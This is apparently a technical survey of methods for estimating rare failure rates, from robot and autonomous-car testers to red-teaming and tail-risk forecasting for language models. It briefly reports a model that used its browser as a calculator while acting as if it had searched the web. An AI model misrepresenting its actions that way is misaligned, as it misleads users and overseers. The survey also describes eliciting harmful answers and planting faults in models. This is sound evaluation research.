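Choosing Q well requires knowing roughly where the failures are. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. They did this for their simulated humanoid robot, where x is its initial posture, and for a car in a racing simulator, where x is the shape of the track.

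The finished robot fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from records of the robot's training, when earlier versions fell much more often. The network also received the stage of training as an input, so it could distinguish the falls of early versions from those of more capable ones.

To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with a new set until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it follows a different procedure:

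1. It draws a starting condition at random and keeps it with probability √f(x). Otherwise it draws again.
2. It runs the agent from there. A failure adds 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. At the end, it divides the total by the number of runs and multiplies it by the average of √f(x) over a large random sample. This average is cheap because it needs no further runs of the agent.

The square root gives the most precise estimate when f is correct. For example, suppose 1% of postures are hard and lead to a fall 1% of the time, while the rest are easy and lead to a fall once in a million runs. Using the square root splits the tests about equally between the two groups and requires about 25 times fewer runs than random testing. Sampling in direct proportion to f would put 99% of the tests on the hard postures. A rare fall from an easy posture would then have a weight of about 100, and the estimate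 would vary so much that the method would need as many runs as random testing.

The top two rows of the results table are medians over five agents, and the bottom two are the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
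| Find one failure, robot | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, robot | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The time savings were smaller because the predictor needs training. Finding a failure of the robot took 77 hours with random testing. With the predictor it took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training, so the whole process was 61 times as fast.

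The predictor saves far fewer runs when estimating the failure rate than when finding a failure, because the estimate has to include every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor covers the different kinds well, since badly neglecting one would have made the estimates erratic. This is convincing here because they had measured the true rates separately, with 5 million random runs for the car and 20 million for the robot. A developer who could do that many runs could measure the rate directly and wouldn't need the predictor.

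The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways, though not necessarily equally often. If the finished robot falls a thousand times less often from every posture, all the predictions are too high by the same factor, which cancels out in step 3. But if it has a weakness that earlier versions lacked, the predictor may give the relevant postures a low risk, and the tests will rarely include them. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests, but it helps only with weaknesses common enough for random testing to find.

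### Dense reinforcement learning for cars

This kind of predictor chooses only how a run starts, whereas on a road another driver can create danger at any moment. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a tester to control the surrounding traffic. The other cars normally drive like those in recordings of real traffic, but at selected moments the tester raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. If real drivers would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times and the tester makes it happen half the time, a resulting crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. When the tester intervenes several times in a run, the crash's weight is the product of the ratios for each intervention.

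The reward is unusual because the tester loses points for crashes:

reward = −crash × W₁ × W₂

Here, crash is 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 otherwise. W₁ is the weight of the run under the tester's current policy, and W₂ is its weight under a separate, fixed policy that generates the training runs. The tester doesn't control the fixed policy, so it can't prevent the crashes in those runs. It can reduce the penalty only by making the manoeuvres that led to the crashes more probable, which lowers W₁. Making a manoeuvre ten times as probable cuts the penalty to a tenth.

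Maximising this reward minimises the variance of the crash-rate estimate. It also discourages mode collapse, because a tester that concentrated on one kind of crash would make the others less probable, which would increase their penalties. This protection failed when Feng and colleagues let the tester generate its own training runs. The tester caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress, but its estimates of the crash rate were too low.

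*Dense* reinforcement learning copes with sparse reward by discarding every time step at which a rough calculation shows no risk of a crash in the near future, such as the next second. It then joins the remaining steps as if they were consecutive. In a simpler task, where the tester earned 20 points per crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The tester learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

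The table shows how many test runs are needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulation, three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The evidence is strongest for the 400-metre simulation, where Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million episodes in ordinary traffic. The weighted results matched those episodes on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact. In the track tests, a real car reacted to virtual traffic. Nobody could have driven it 25 million times for comparison, so that number must come from a calculation. The standard formula for the number of drives needed at this precision is about 30/p, where p is the crash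 rate. If the tester missed a kind of crash, p would be too low and the speed-up would look larger.

The estimates are unbiased only for the simulated traffic. The simulation varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather, so the estimates leave out any crash that happens only in fog.

Later work has moved towards safety assessment by outsiders. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 test episodes of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. It estimates a rate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times that of an average human driver. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so this figure excludes crashes caused by faulty sensors.

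*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a crash-rate estimate of this kind with something like a driving test, which checks basic skills in situations chosen beforehand. According to *Part II* (2026), the car meets each situation three times and fails if it crashes even once. A car that crashes in a given situation 10% of the time would still pass it 73% of the time, so the driving test can't replace the estimate.

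### Language models have no agreed traffic

Importance sampling needs P(x), the probability of each situation in normal use. For cars, it comes from recordings of public roads, but no comparable record exists for language models. People ask a bank's assistant and a coding agent for very different things, and their requests change with the news and with each new feature. Attackers also adapt to the model. Companies hold the best records, but these are private conversations that they can't simply publish.

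The failure rate can depend more on the choice of P than on anything the tester finds. Suppose a certain disguised request gets a harmful answer half the time. If one request in 1,000 has that form, it causes one failure in 2,000 requests. If one in 10 million does, it causes one failure in 20 million. *SCARCE* (2026) makes part of this choice explicit by treating the share of attackers among users as an adjustable number, but someone still has to choose that number and decide how the attackers behave.

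In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's own records of past ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. A judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those after the model's release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

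Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the later rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 54%. Prompts chosen because they caused trouble are therefore a poor guide to rates, even when they come from real users.

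The simulation did less well when compared with assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer to the actual rates in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Its worst error involved a model that used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what people asked. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who had allowed this use of their data, so the results may not hold for businesses or programmers.

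Outsiders can define an artificial distribution instead. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) converts random numbers into strings of tokens and estimates how often these cause extremely long or repetitive answers. It builds the estimate in stages. If 10% of prompts pass one level of severity, 10% of those pass the next and 10% of those reach the target, the target's probability is 1 in 1,000. The artificial distribution allows a fair comparison of models on the same prompts. But the strings need not resemble anything a person would type, and changing the distribution changed the estimates substantially, so the paper warns against reading them as rates in actual use.

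Importance sampling works well where researchers can define P completely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, with every combination equally likely. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The sampling method learned which values caused errors, and needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of problem and model with too few failures to measure, though developers would most want help with those.

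### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Even if a developer tests a model on a sample of realistic requests, the model may answer a million times as many in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what happens at that larger scale. They start from a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that gets a harmless answer in one test might still get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts.

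The forecast uses only the ten requests with the highest probabilities. Write Q(n) for the probability that only one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, a pattern that the mathematics of extreme values predicts under fairly general conditions. For example:

| One request in | Elicitation probability | Exponent (power of ten) |
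|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) | −1.78 |

Each exponent is two thirds of the one above it. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw no failure would learn that 100,000 requests are likely to include one with a 1 in 60 chance of causing a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. Underestimating the risk gives a developer false confidence, and the method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

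Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The test requests and the later requests also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, as attackers do.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the probability of any harmful answer by changing the internal signals in a copy of the model so that the copy gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimates were about the same as those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and, like every method here, a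 reliable judge.

They also showed that one answer per request is little evidence of whether a model can fail. Llama-3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Small changes in wording also made a huge difference. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000. A probability measured for one wording may therefore be almost useless for predicting how often the model will fail when users ask the same question in different words.

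Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both groups, which would make this an easier test than predicting risks for requests on new topics.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that importance sampling over prompts is also at least as hard as finding a prompt that causes the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, however common the failure is. The paper proposes an alternative that needs no example of the failure. It fits a smooth curve to the model's internal signals and calculates how often they would cross the threshold for failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a method of this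 kind tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. A developer may prefer an overestimate to an estimate of zero, but could waste effort on failures that hardly ever happen.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes yet another approach, fine-tuning a model so that its highest risk scores become easier to forecast.

### When a search finds nothing

When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their robot, 36 never fell during random testing, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The predictor soon found failures in the weaker versions, and selecting with it yielded a robot more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

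The more likely the tester was to find a fault if there was one, the more strongly a search that finds nothing suggests that there is none. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has a certain fault.

| Chance that the tester would find the fault | Chance of a fault after a search that finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
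| 99% | 1% |

A larger budget helps only if it raises the figure in the left-hand column, which more attempts by a collapsed tester would hardly do.

The developer can estimate how often the tester misses faults by planting some. For a chatbot, this could mean training several copies to give a prohibited answer under different conditions, then running the full search on each. If the tester finds all 30 planted faults, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. Real faults may be harder to find, since people tend to plant faults they can imagine.

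Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. In Anthropic's comparison of attack strategies, Anvil found 30 of the 48 types that people used, or 62.5%. If Anvil found the same share of all types, the 36 it used would be 62.5% of a total of about 58, four more than the 54 that Anvil and people found together. This assumes that the types people find easily are no easier than others for Anvil to find. But both probably try obvious strategies first, so the true total is likely higher.

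A developer can also try the method on an earlier version of the system that fails often enough for random tests to measure its failure rate. If the weighted estimate agrees with the measured rate, the tester has probably not neglected any important failure in that version, though the newer version may still fail in other ways.

A report of a search that found no failures should include the smallest failure rate the search could have detected and the kind of use it covered. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4. Before checking, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit after release found none. The only evidence that the audit could have detected one is that it would have caught the calculator behaviour in an earlier model. They also note that a sample of a million conversations would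 probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

Running random tests alongside the search can put an upper limit on the failure rate that doesn't depend on the tester. In the car example, the tester's five weighted failures gave an estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the developer also runs 1,000 random tests and sees no failures, the total failure rate, including failures in low sun and any others the tester missed, is below 30 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 3 in 10,000 would take 10,000 random tests without a failure. The car's true rate is 2 in 10,000, so it would have only a 14% chance of passing them all.
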